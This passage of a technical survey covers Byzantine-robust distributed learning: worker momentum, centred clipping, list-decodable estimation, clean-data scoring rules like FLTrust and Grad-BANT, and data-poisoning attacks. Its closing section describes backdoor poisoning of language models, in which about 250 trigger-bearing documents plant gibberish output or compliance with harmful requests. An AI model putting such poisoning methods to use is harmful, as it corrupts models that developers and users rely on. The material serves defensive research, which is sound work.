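σ² · w² · ( 1 + (1 − w)² + (1 − w)⁴ + … ) = σ² · w/(2 − w)

The momentum weights add up to one, so a constant bias keeps its full size. The honest noise falls to 23% of its original size with w = 0.1, and to 7% with w = 0.01. An attacker who shifts each coordinate by one standard deviation of the original noise is then 4.4 or 14 of the reduced standard deviations from the mean, where a robust rule can easily reject it. To stay hidden, the attacker must reduce the shift by the same factor. Momentum therefore helps even if the server never identifies the Byzantine workers.

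The averaging has to happen before aggregation. If the server applies momentum to the aggregate, momentum leaves the bias already in it unchanged.

Past gradients come from older parameters, so a long average is accurate only if the model moves slowly. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore make both w and the learning rate shrink in proportion to 1/√T. For workers with the same data, they prove that the average squared gradient is then of order

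σ · √( (1/n + ε)/T )

which goes to zero as T grows, unlike the error of a history-free method. The proof works with any rule whose expected squared error is at most a fixed multiple of ε times the honest spread. The term ε limits the benefit of adding workers. With 1,000 workers and ε = 0.1, the sum 1/n + ε is 0.101, so ignoring constants, training converges about as fast as with ten honest workers and no attackers.

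Ruan and colleagues extended this in 2026 to workers with different data, using the robustness coefficient κ and the heterogeneity bounds G and B from the previous section. Without momentum, the average squared gradient levels off at order

κσ²/(1 − κB²) + κG²/(1 − κB²)

Worker momentum removes the first term but leaves the second, because differences in the data persist from round to round just as an attacker's bias does. Reaching the floor takes the same order of time with or without momentum.

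The noise floor can be high. When 10% of the workers are Byzantine, the trimmed mean's bound on κ is 0.84. If B is zero, the floor is about 0.84σ² (ignoring constants), so training may stop improving when the true gradient is about as large as the error of a single mini-batch gradient. Ruan and colleagues prove that this floor is tight, but again only for a specially constructed rule. The two training problems give a smaller lower bound, of order εσ², that applies to every history-free rule.

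Further experiments on MNIST with 17 honest workers tested the two sources of error, noisy gradients and differences between workers' data, separately. With similar data and mini-batches of a single image, the robust rules did much worse than plain averaging with momentum, and adding worker momentum nearly closed the gap. With very different data and mini-batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference. When four of the 17 workers attacked, with noisy gradients and very different data, momentum helped in every case but never fully closed the gap.

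### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed a new aggregation rule, centred clipping, which uses the previous round's aggregate as a starting point. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It sets v to the previous aggregate.
2. It computes the difference mᵢ − v for every worker.
3. If a difference is longer than a set radius τ, it shortens it to length τ.
4. It averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

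The server can repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new v, but one pass is often enough. The running time is of order nd because the server never compares workers with each other.

Suppose the seven workers send the usual numbers, the previous aggregate is 1 and the radius τ is 0.5. The honest differences are all within the radius and add up to 0.1. If the two Byzantine workers both send −6.05, the server shortens each of their differences to −0.5, and the result is 1 − 0.9/7 = 0.87. Sending −1,000 would have the same effect. If the attackers push in the same direction every round, the error grows slightly because each round starts from a biased aggregate, but it settles at ετ/(1 − ε) as long as the server does not shorten any honest differences. With 20% Byzantine workers, that is a quarter of τ.

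A bad starting point is a bigger problem. If v were 5 and the attackers sent 10, the server would shorten every difference to 0.5, and one pass would lower v only to 4.79.

The radius τ also has to suit the noise. If it is too large, the attackers gain influence, and if it is too small, the server clips honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof sets τ using the variance of the honest vectors, which *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy* criticizes as impractical. The proof also covers only corrupt fractions up to about 10%, and its constants are large. At ε = 0.1, it allows a squared error of roughly 800 times the honest variance, compared with 0.84 times for the trimmed mean. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimize these constants.

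The rule did much better in their experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine (11 for the inner-product manipulation attack). Momentum improved nearly all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers. It also did well in a test without attackers in which half the MNIST images belonged to one class and a quarter to another. Krum, the median and the geometric median learned only these two classes and reached 75% accuracy, because they treated gradients from rarer classes as outliers.

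Attackers can use the previous aggregate too, since they can work it out from two successive models. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) tested an attack called ROP that targets centred clipping. In one CIFAR-10 setting with twelve defence configurations, accuracy ranged from 18% to 58% under ROP and from 47% to 82% under a simple bit-flipping attack.

### Keeping a record of each worker

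A server can also use history to identify the attackers. Suppose it adds up each worker's deviations from the typical gradient. An honest worker's errors partly cancel, so after t rounds its total in each coordinate is about σ√t, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one round. A worker that shifts every coordinate by σ in the same direction each round has a total of about σt, which is four times an honest worker's total after 16 rounds. To stay hidden for 10,000 rounds, it would have to keep its average shift to roughly a hundredth of σ.

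ByzantineSGD, which Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li proposed in 2018, uses this principle for convex losses. As Dorfman and colleagues describe it, the server tracks statistics such as the inner products between each worker's gradients and the parameters, and uses medians to filter out workers whose totals have drifted too far. Karimireddy and colleagues call ByzantineSGD's guarantees optimal for convex losses. SafeguardSGD, from 2020, extends the approach to non-convex losses and can also avoid saddle points.

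These methods have two drawbacks compared with momentum. SafeguardSGD's proof requires a fixed upper limit on the error of every honest gradient, which rules out even Gaussian noise. Removing workers is also risky, because the method might permanently remove an honest worker with unusual gradients. SafeguardSGD can instead clear its list of suspects at regular intervals, but Karimireddy and colleagues warn that the results then depend on the choice of intervals.

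### Variance reduction

Momentum reduces noise by averaging gradients over time, while variance reduction computes the gradient of the same mini-batch at two successive parameter settings and takes the difference. When the settings are close together, most of the sampling error cancels. For example, if the loss at a data point z is (x − z)²/2, its gradient is x − z, so moving the model from x to x′ changes the gradient by exactly x′ − x, whichever points the mini-batch contains. A worker can therefore start from an exact gradient, update it by adding these differences, and occasionally recompute it on all its data so that errors do not build up.

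Byz-VR-MARINA combines gradient estimates of this kind with a robust aggregation rule. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) extends it to training where only some workers take part in each round. A randomly chosen group may then have a Byzantine majority, which no aggregation rule can withstand. The extended method clips the gradient differences to limit the damage from such a round. Dorfman and colleagues point out that guarantees for such methods concern the loss on a fixed training set, not on new data.

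Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a similar correction. The bound on the average squared gradient then falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, the bound shrinks by a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

### When attackers change places

All these methods rely on the set of Byzantine workers staying the same for long periods. With w = 0.01, a worker that becomes honest again retains 37% of its false momentum after 100 rounds. Suppose an adversary controls ten of 100 workers at a time and moves to a new ten every 20 rounds. After 120 rounds, it has corrupted the momentum of 60 workers.

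Dorfman and colleagues compare how many rounds of history each method needs. In a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ByzantineSGD uses all 10,000, SafeguardSGD about 300 and worker momentum about 100. Their method, DynaBRO, needs about ten on average.

DynaBRO replaces long averages with occasional large mini-batches. In each round, the server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on. The workers compute gradients on mini-batches of size 1, 2ᴶ⁻¹ and 2ᴶ, and the server aggregates each size separately. It then adds 2ᴶ times the difference between the aggregates for the two larger sizes, 2ᴶ and 2ᴶ⁻¹, to the aggregate for size 1. On average, the corrections for successive values of J cancel except at the ends, so the result has the low bias of a mini-batch nearly as large as the number of rounds. Because large values of J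 are rare, a worker computes only about 20 gradients per round on average when there are 10,000 rounds.

The multiplied difference can be very large if workers switch between honest and Byzantine during the computation, so DynaBRO discards it when it looks implausible. The proof for changing attackers also requires a fixed limit on every honest gradient's error. Under these conditions, the method converges almost as fast as it would with fixed attackers, provided that the attackers change in at most about √T of the T rounds, or about 100 rounds out of 10,000.

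### Recent comparisons

More momentum does not always help, even with fixed attackers. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, trained an image network with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, with five of 25 workers Byzantine and very uneven data. The workers sent momentum to the server, which applied bucketing, took the geometric median, and then used Muon, an optimizer that rescales the update for each weight matrix to be equally strong in all directions. Under an attack that adapted its direction during training, accuracy depended on w as follows.

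| Weight of the newest gradient, w | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 (no momentum) | 73.4% |
| 0.3 | 82.7% |
| 0.1 | 74.0% |
| 0.03 | 51.0% |

According to the theory, w should be small for long training runs, but these runs lasted only 500 rounds. An average over 30 or more rounds may respond too slowly for runs this short.

With w = 0.1, Muon reached 74.0% under this attack, while the best of the other three optimizers in the main comparison reached 41.3%. Much of this gap has little to do with robustness, because Muon also learned far faster without an attack. In a separate test, Malinovsky and colleagues started Muon and a simpler way of normalizing updates from the same trained model. Under a strong attack, accuracy was 83.7% with Muon and 82.3% with the simpler method.

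They also trained a language model with 38 million parameters on short children's stories, using seven honest and two Byzantine workers. With Muon, perplexity per byte, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 1.88 to 1.94 under the most damaging attack. With AdamW, a widely used optimizer, it rose from 2.27 to 2.36.

Malinovsky and colleagues compared the geometric median with plain averaging, applying both after bucketing and with worker momentum. Under the milder attacks, averaging did at least as well in all twelve comparisons. The researchers then let the attackers test four candidate vectors on the geometric median before choosing one. The accuracy of averaging fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing, and that of the geometric median fell from 88.1% to 36.5%.

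## When most of the data is corrupt

All the aggregation rules described so far need an honest majority, since an adversary who controls half the data can make it look as plausible as the honest half. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what can still be learned when the honest fraction α is one half or less. In its setting, αN of the N data points are drawn independently from the true distribution. The adversary sees these points and adds the other (1 − α)N, about which the learner assumes nothing.

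### A short list of answers

Suppose α = 0.2 and the data fall into five equally large clusters, centred at −200, −100, 0, 100 and 200, each with standard deviation 1. Any of the five could be the honest one. If the learner answers 0, it is right in one case and off by 100 or 200 in the other four. No other single answer does better, because no number is less than 50 from two centres. But a list of all five centres is certain to contain a good answer.

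In list-decodable learning, the learner outputs a list of limited length, and at least one entry must lie within a stated error of the truth. Charikar and colleagues credit the idea to Balcan and colleagues, who introduced it for clustering in 2008.

The list can be short even when the clusters overlap. Assume the honest data have variance at most s² in every direction, and call any group of αN points with this property a candidate. If two candidates share a fraction β of their points, the mean of the shared points lies within s/√β of each candidate's mean, so the two candidates' means are at most 2s/√β apart. Candidates whose means are more than 2s√(2/α) apart must therefore share less than a fraction α/2 of their points, and N points can contain fewer than 2/α such candidates. If the learner finds as many candidates as it can whose means are all this far apart, and lists those means, the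 honest mean lies within 2s√(2/α) of one of them. For α = 0.2, the list has at most nine entries and the error is at most 6.3s, whatever the number of parameters.

Finding the candidates this way is hopeless in practice. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 points out of 100.

### One parameter vector for each point

Charikar and colleagues found a method that runs in polynomial time. In ordinary training, all data points share one parameter vector, so a single corrupt point can spoil the result for the rest. Their method gives each point i its own vector xᵢ, and the adversary can then affect the honest points' vectors only through a penalty that keeps all the vectors close together. The penalty is proportional to the size of an ellipse that contains all of them, where "size" means the sum of the squared half-axes. If r is the radius of the region of allowed parameters, the method works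 as follows:

1. It gives each point a weight of 1.
2. It chooses all the xᵢ together so as to minimize the weighted sum of the points' losses plus the penalty.
3. If the size of the ellipse is at most 6r²/α, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it looks for a replacement for each xᵢ. The replacement must be an average of at least αN/2 of the vectors, and it should fit point i as well as possible.
5. It lowers each point's weight in proportion to how much worse the replacement fits than xᵢ did. The worst point loses all its weight. The method then returns to step 2.

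An honest point resembles the other honest points, so an average of their vectors fits it nearly as well as its own vector does. A corrupt point with an extreme loss can move its own vector far away and stretch the ellipse, but then no average of many vectors fits it. Corrupt points can pass this test if they form a large cluster of their own, so the method cannot always narrow the answer down to one.

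The reweighting resembles filtering, but the proof doesn't need an honest majority. It shows that whenever the method has to continue, the fraction of weight the honest points lose is at most half the fraction lost by the data as a whole. The honest points therefore keep at least half their weight until the method stops.

The final ellipse contains a parameter setting whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most 18sr/√α. The original region has size d·r² by the same measure. With a million parameters and α = 0.2, the method narrows the search from a region of size 1,000,000r² to one of size at most 30r².

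If the losses are strongly convex, the honest points' vectors lie close together, and the learner can also produce a list. It divides the vectors into clusters and runs the method again on each cluster with a smaller radius. A division could split the honest group, so the learner divides the vectors at random several times, in a way that usually keeps nearby vectors together, and uses the results on which most runs agree.

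For estimating a mean, the list has order 1/α entries, and the best of them has an error of order

s · √( log(2/α)/α )

This requires at least d/α data points in total, and the honest distribution needs only bounded variance. The learner can also return a shorter list if it accepts a larger error bound. With α = 0.2, the theorem allows a list of ten, or a list of five with an error bound about 1.7 times as large.

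### From means to other losses

The method can estimate more than means because the proof uses the honest data only through their gradients. In the bounds above, s² is an upper bound on the variance of the honest points' gradients in any direction, at every allowed parameter setting. For the squared loss minimized by the mean, the gradients have the same variance as the data. The same theorem applies to linear and logistic regression, though their gradients are different.

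The bound isn't always useful, however. In logistic regression, a model with all parameters at zero has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If s and r are both 1 and α = 0.2, the theorem guarantees only that the excess loss is at most 40. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that their result is essentially vacuous for this kind of problem. The theorem also requires convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

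### Smaller errors and longer lists

Charikar and colleagues left open whether an error of order s/√α is the best possible. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) showed that the answer depends on the tails of the honest data. The table omits constant factors.

| Assumption about honest data | Best possible error | α = 0.2 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
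| Bounded variance | s/√α | 2.2s | 10s |
| Bounded fourth moments | s/α^(1/4) | 1.5s | 3.2s |
| Gaussian | s√log(1/α) | 1.3s | 2.1s |

The Gaussian rate may be unachievable in practice. According to *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (2022), the 2017 paper also proved that any statistical query algorithm needs more than polynomial time or data to achieve this rate. Statistical query algorithms are a broad class of algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages.

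Other work made the computation faster. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) extended filtering to the case where only a minority of the data is honest. When it is unclear which points to remove, the algorithm keeps several reweighted versions of the dataset and continues with each. It runs in time of order N²d/α², ignoring logarithmic factors, and assumes only that the honest data have bounded variance. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) reduced the time to roughly that of a principal component analysis, the standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Its algorithm returns a list of at most 2/α entries.

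In all these results, even the best entry has an error that grows as α falls. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) showed that a longer list can remove this limitation for Gaussian data with known variance. To get within δ of the mean, measured in standard deviations, it needs a list of length

exp( O( log²(1/α)/δ² ) )

A rough calculation explains the formula. Suppose most of the data form one Gaussian cloud around zero, and the adversary wants many other points at distance δ to look like possible honest means. A cloud centred at such a point and holding a share α of the data lies almost entirely beneath the main one. The adversary need only supply the thin tail that sticks out, a share of roughly exp(−log²(1/α)/(2δ²)) of the data. It can therefore create about as many false means as the inverse of this share, and the list has to cover them all.

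The list length doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and the running time is polynomial if α and δ are fixed, but the constants are enormous. For α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the calculation above gives more than 10⁵⁰ false means.

### Choosing with a few trusted points

A list is of limited use to someone who needs one model, so Charikar and colleagues also defined the semi-verified model, in which the learner has a few extra data points known to come from the true distribution. They state informally that about log K trusted points are enough to choose from a list of K answers.

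A voting procedure shows why. Take two candidate means, A and B, and let each trusted point vote for the nearer one. Suppose A is within e of the true mean and B is at least 2e + 4s from A. Only a trusted point's position along the line from A to B matters, and the halfway mark is at least 2s beyond the true mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, a trusted point votes for B with probability at most ¼. With q trusted points, the probability that B gets half the votes or more is at most exp(−q/8). A has at most K − 1 such rivals, so it beats all of them with 99% probability if

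q ≥ 8 · log(100K)

That is 56 trusted points for a list of ten and 93 for a list of a thousand.

The learner doesn't know which candidate is A. For each candidate, it finds the distance to the farthest rival that the candidate fails to beat, then chooses the candidate for which this distance is smallest. For A, the distance is less than 2e + 4s. Any candidate farther than 2e + 4s from A loses to A, so its distance is larger than A's and it isn't chosen. The chosen candidate is therefore within 2e + 4s of A, and so within 3e + 4s of the true mean.

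The number of trusted points needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because each vote concerns a single direction. If the learner simply averaged 56 trusted points in a million dimensions, its error would be about 134s. Instead, it uses the trusted data only to identify the real cluster and gets its precision from the untrusted data.

A learner can also do without trusted points by returning a longer list of answers. If a problem is solvable with three trusted points and α = 0.2, the learner can draw triples from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each as if it were trusted. On average, one triple in 125 is entirely honest, so a few hundred answers will probably include a good one.

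*A Data Prism* (2017) applied the model to crowdsourcing. Many people each judge a few yes-or-no items, but only a fraction α of the people are reliable. The number of verified answers needed depends on α and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of items.

### Scoring gradients against clean data

In distributed training, the server has to choose one update in every round. If it kept five possible updates each round and followed them all, it would have nearly ten million models after ten rounds. A server with a small clean dataset can instead use that data to judge each worker's update. Zeno, from 2019, uses such data to estimate how much each update would lower the loss, subtracts a penalty for the update's length, and averages the updates with the highest scores.

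Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the direction of the clean gradient instead. Their setting is federated learning, in which devices such as phones train a model together without sharing their data. In each round, the server computes its own gradient g₀ on the clean data. It gives worker i a trust score wᵢ, which is the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales every gradient to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average:

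F = ( Σ wᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ ) / Σ wᵢ

Every vector with a positive weight points broadly the same way as g₀, so their average does too, even if most workers are Byzantine. Ruan and colleagues note that the robustness coefficient κ cannot describe such a rule. If all the workers sent the same vector, a rule with a finite κ would have to output it, but FLTrust would rescale it, or ignore it if it pointed the wrong way.

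Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 clean examples. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, when 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the data is split unevenly among workers.

| | Average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84 | 46 | 76 | 75 | 82 |
| Attack on Krum | 76 | 10 | 48 | 36 | 82 |
| Attack on the trimmed mean | 19 | 49 | 28 | 25 | 80 |
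| Attack on FLTrust | 10 | 42 | 31 | 18 | 80 |

On MNIST, FLTrust still worked when 90% of the workers were Byzantine. Across six datasets, it tolerated at least 40% Byzantine workers when they used the attack designed against it.

Each part of the rule mattered. When the server kept negative cosines, accuracy on MNIST fell to about 10% under every attack. Without the rescaling, attackers who enlarged their gradients reduced accuracy to 6%. When the server added its own gradient to the average with a weight of 1, the attack on FLTrust reduced accuracy to 6%, compared with 94% for the standard version.

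Attackers who know g₀ may be able to do more damage than these tests suggest. Mini-batch noise makes honest gradients point in very different directions, so their cosines with g₀ can be small. If the honest cosines are about 0.1, ten attackers among 100 workers could send vectors at 45 degrees to g₀, with cosines of 0.71, and receive 44% of the total weight. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs may exist.

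### Newer scoring rules

*Bant* (2025) again uses the loss on the server's data. One version weights each gradient by how much it reduces this loss, and another searches in every round for the weights that reduce it most. The method needs only one honest worker. The workers' data must be similar but need not be identically distributed.

Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, developed a related method called Grad-BANT. With learning rate γ and largest curvature L, it gives worker i the score

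⟨g₀, gᵢ⟩ − (Lγ/2) · ‖gᵢ‖²

A step along −gᵢ lowers the loss on the clean data by at least γ times this score, so the step is guaranteed to lower that loss when the score is positive. The server ignores workers with negative scores and weights the others by their average scores over recent rounds. To reduce communication, the workers compress their gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve the inner products used to compute the scores.

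The next table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and evenly distributed data. The column headings give the share of Byzantine workers. TS-finetuned is one of three baselines whose label apparently stands for "trust score".

| | No attack | Wrong labels, 60% | Reversed gradients, 60% | Random vectors, 40% | *A Little Is Enough*, 60% | Inner-product manipulation, 70% |
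|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 91.7 | 27.6 | 33.1 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Zeno | 91.9 | 36.1 | 85.9 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| FLTrust | 76.7 | 70.4 | 59.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| TS-finetuned | 92.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 63.0 |
| Grad-BANT | 91.0 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 62.0 | 53.9 | 82.7 |

Grad-BANT was by far the best under inner-product manipulation, but TS-finetuned clearly beat it under two other attacks. FLTrust's result against random vectors is hard to explain. In a network with 11 million parameters, a random vector is almost exactly perpendicular to g₀, with a typical cosine of 0.0003, so FLTrust should give it practically no weight. Without an attack, FLTrust also did much worse than averaging, unlike in the paper that introduced it. The settings of this comparison may not have suited it.

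### What the clean data guarantee

Cao and colleagues state a convergence theorem for any number of Byzantine workers, but their proof does not establish convergence. It bounds the distance between FLTrust's output and the true gradient by a sum that includes twice the true gradient's length, which allows an update in the opposite direction. With learning rate γ, an exact gradient step reduces the distance to the minimum by at most a fraction γL of that distance. The permitted error can increase it by a fraction 2γL, so the proof does not show that the model gets closer to the minimum.

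The theorem for Grad-BANT avoids this problem. It assumes that the squared distance between the clean gradient g₀ and the honest workers' average gradient g is at most η₀ + η₁‖g‖², with η₁ below 1. Without compression and with a small learning rate, the average squared gradient then falls to a floor of about

2η₀/(1 − η₁)

The honest fraction α affects only the number of rounds, which grows as 1/α. If the server ignored the workers and trained only on its own clean data, it would stop where g₀ is zero, and there the assumption limits ‖g‖² to η₀/(1 − η₁), half the theorem's bound. The theorem therefore shows that Byzantine workers can do little harm, but it doesn't show that using honest workers improves on training with the server's data alone.

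The evidence for their usefulness is experimental. Shestakov and colleagues compared training a network on the clean images alone with training the same network using Grad-BANT when 60% of the workers had wrong labels. Accuracy is in percent.

| Clean images | Clean images alone, best | Grad-BANT, best | Grad-BANT, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.7 | 84.4 | 68.3 |
| 500 | 43.9 | 84.1 | 67.4 |
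| 1,000 | 54.2 | 83.9 | 62.2 |
| 1,500 | 60.9 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 | 65.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 |

The workers' data helped greatly, even though most workers were Byzantine. The best accuracy hardly depended on the number of clean images, but with 1,000 or fewer it fell sharply before the end of training. A server with so few images might not notice when to stop. (The paper's text gives 89.4% and 91.3% for the runs with 100 and 1,500 images, which contradicts its own table.)

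### Biased or poisoned clean data

The clean set's composition matters more than its size. When 1,500 clean images covered only five of the ten classes, Grad-BANT's accuracy peaked at 82.8% but fell to 63.6% by the end. With two classes, it never exceeded 16%. Changes in the images' appearance did less damage. Grey images lowered the best accuracy by one point, and strong distortions lowered it by eight.

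FLTrust tolerates moderate bias in its clean set. In an unbiased clean set for CIFAR-10, each class supplies 10% of the examples. When one class supplied 40%, accuracy under the attack on FLTrust fell from 80% to 73%, and at 60% it fell to 32%. When one class supplied 80%, the model did no better than guessing, even without an attack.

Bias is a particular problem when honest workers hold different data, because a useful update from an unusual worker can lower accuracy on the server's examples. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) therefore compares each update with the others. The server measures how the update changes accuracy on 1,000 clean examples, subtracts the median change for that round and divides by a robust measure of spread. This is fairer to unusual workers, but it partly brings back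 the need for an honest majority. If most updates are malicious, the median reflects them, and a typical malicious update gets a middling score instead of a very low one.

Ruan and colleagues object that a server often has no clean dataset. Cao and colleagues consider 100 examples practical to collect, and point out that Google had its own employees type on its phone keyboard to create such a set. They concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the clean data or if the data come from the internet, but they did not test this. If poisoned examples reversed g₀, the server would give honest workers no weight and follow the attackers. Because g₀ is a plain average over the server's examples, a few with very large gradients could be enough to reverse it.

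The voting procedure for choosing from a list is less fragile because each trusted point has only one vote. Genuine trusted points vote wrongly at most a quarter of the time, so with enough trusted points, the right candidate still wins if fewer than a third of them are false.

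## How well the assumption of a bounded corrupt fraction fits real training

Every guarantee so far assumes that the adversary controls at most a known share of the workers or the data, and most also assume it can send any vector. Real training may not match either assumption. Someone who wants to influence a model often has no access to the gradient computation but can easily supply bad data, for example by opening an account or publishing a web page. The server also cannot directly measure how many of its workers are bad.

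### Turning false gradients into false data

Under data poisoning, a worker can send only vectors that some dataset would produce, and it usually has to choose that dataset before training starts. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani et al., 2022) proves that, in some convex problems, an attacker that can steer the model to a chosen target with false gradients can also steer it arbitrarily close to that target with false data, despite these restrictions.

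The paper's setting is personalized federated learning, in which each user has their own model and all users share a global one. Training minimizes the sum of the users' losses plus a penalty on the distance between each user's model and the global model. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and false gradients that converge to a fixed vector. It also requires that a user who supplies enough data consistent with a given model ends up with roughly that model. The paper proves this last property for linear and logistic regression.

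The proof replaces the false gradients with a false personal model, and then replaces that model with false data. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance, so that the global model is the average of the users' personal models. If ten honest users have so much data that their models stay at 1, an attacker who wants the global model to be 0 needs a personal model of −10. The attacker can get one by labelling a large dataset the way a user with that model would.

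In linear regression, an attacker needs only one data point, but its label has to grow with the square of the number of users, so a simple outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid this by using many points of ordinary size, but the number needed grows at the same rate.

In a test on MNIST with ten honest users holding 6,000 images each, one attacker tried to make the global model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attacker estimated the other users' gradients from the latest change in the global model. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance between each user's model and the global model, which makes the global model the average of the users' models. It failed when the distance was not squared, which makes the global model their geometric median.

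Because of the equivalence, impossibility results also apply to data poisoning. If a tenth of the users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest users' preferred models will be less than one ninth of the largest distance between any two of those preferred models.

The theorem does not cover whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so no amount of data can determine the parameters uniquely. The argument applies to the last layer if the other layers are fixed.

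*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests data poisoning on full networks. The attacker starts from a malicious gradient and adjusts the pixels of a few images until they produce a similar gradient. The match is usually imperfect because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust, and the network has far more parameters.

Poisoned images that imitated the attack in *A Little Is Enough* made three of four training runs diverge under plain averaging, although they made up 1% of the data. When the server used MultiKrum set to withstand 10% corruption, poisoning 5% of the data drastically reduced accuracy. The attack was much weaker when the server used Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each update. Poisoning 20% of the images then lowered the best accuracy from 67.1% to 62.1% and increased the passes through the data needed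 to reach it from four to 22. In the same setup, a 1% share of false gradients, sent directly to the server, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

The attacker in these experiments knows the current parameters and makes new images for every step. Someone who publishes images before training begins can't do either. The results show that requiring workers to send data instead of gradients is weak protection, but not that ordinary web poisoning is as harmful as a gradient attack.

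### What an attacker gains by sending arbitrary vectors

If bad data are the realistic threat, a defence against arbitrary vectors might be excessive. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that it costs little. They consider losses whose gradient is large wherever the loss is well above its minimum, and write the strength of this property as a constant that plays the role of the smallest curvature λ. Under data poisoning, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an excess loss below order

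(f/n) · G²/λ

The trimmed mean with worker momentum reaches this order even against fully Byzantine workers. It also converges at the best possible speed up to a factor of L/λ, and the researchers suspect that a better lower bound would close this gap.

They also let b of the m data points on every worker be bad. The unavoidable error is then of order

(f/n) · G²/λ + (b/m) · σ²/λ

where σ² is the noise in the gradient of a single data point. Suppose a tenth of all the data is bad. It does more harm concentrated on a tenth of the workers than spread over all of them if G² is larger than σ², which is plausible when workers hold very different data. If their data are alike, spreading it does more harm.

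This analysis assumes that honest workers get fresh data each round. With a fixed training set, a model can fit its training data better than new data, and in that setting Byzantine workers can do more damage than workers with poisoned data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, measured this through stability, which is how much replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any data point. A stable method generalizes well because it cannot depend much on any one example.

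The analysis covers a rule that averages the n − f gradients with the smallest directional variance. For convex losses and n − f honest workers with m points each, the usual bound on the change from replacing one example is proportional to 1/((n − f)m). Poisoned workers add a term of order f/(n − f), which is f·m times as large, as if all the examples on the f bad workers had changed at once. Byzantine workers add a term of order √(f/(n − 2f)) if they make up at least a third of the workers. With 15 workers, five of them bad, the two terms are 0.5 and 1, ignoring constants. With seven bad workers, they are 0.9 and 2.6.

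The difference arises because Byzantine workers can observe the honest gradients and react. In the proof, they send a vector that the rule accepts and that pulls the model one way. If one honest example changes, they detect the slight change in that worker's gradient and switch to an enormous vector, which the rule rejects, so the one example changes the direction of the whole training run. A poisoned worker cannot do this because its data is fixed beforehand.

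The proof uses an artificial linear loss and doesn't establish such a gap when fewer than a third of the workers are bad. In a simulation with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks did more harm than data poisoning for every number of bad workers from one to seven, but below five the difference may only be a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues point out that cryptography could remove the extra danger of Byzantine attacks. A worker can prove that it computed its gradient from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. This would restrict a Byzantine worker to data poisoning, which the proof does not prevent.

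### A fixed number of poisoned documents

All these results measure the adversary by its share of the workers or data, though the share seems to matter much less than the number of poisoned examples for backdoors in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones. Each poisoned document contained normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor works if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

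The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 (about 420,000 tokens) in models of every size tested.

| Model | Training tokens (standard ratio) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Larger models learn more from each example, so model size might have compensated for the extra clean data, but other experiments suggest this is unlikely to be the full explanation. When the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. For poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, success again depended mainly on the number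 of poisoned examples the model had seen.

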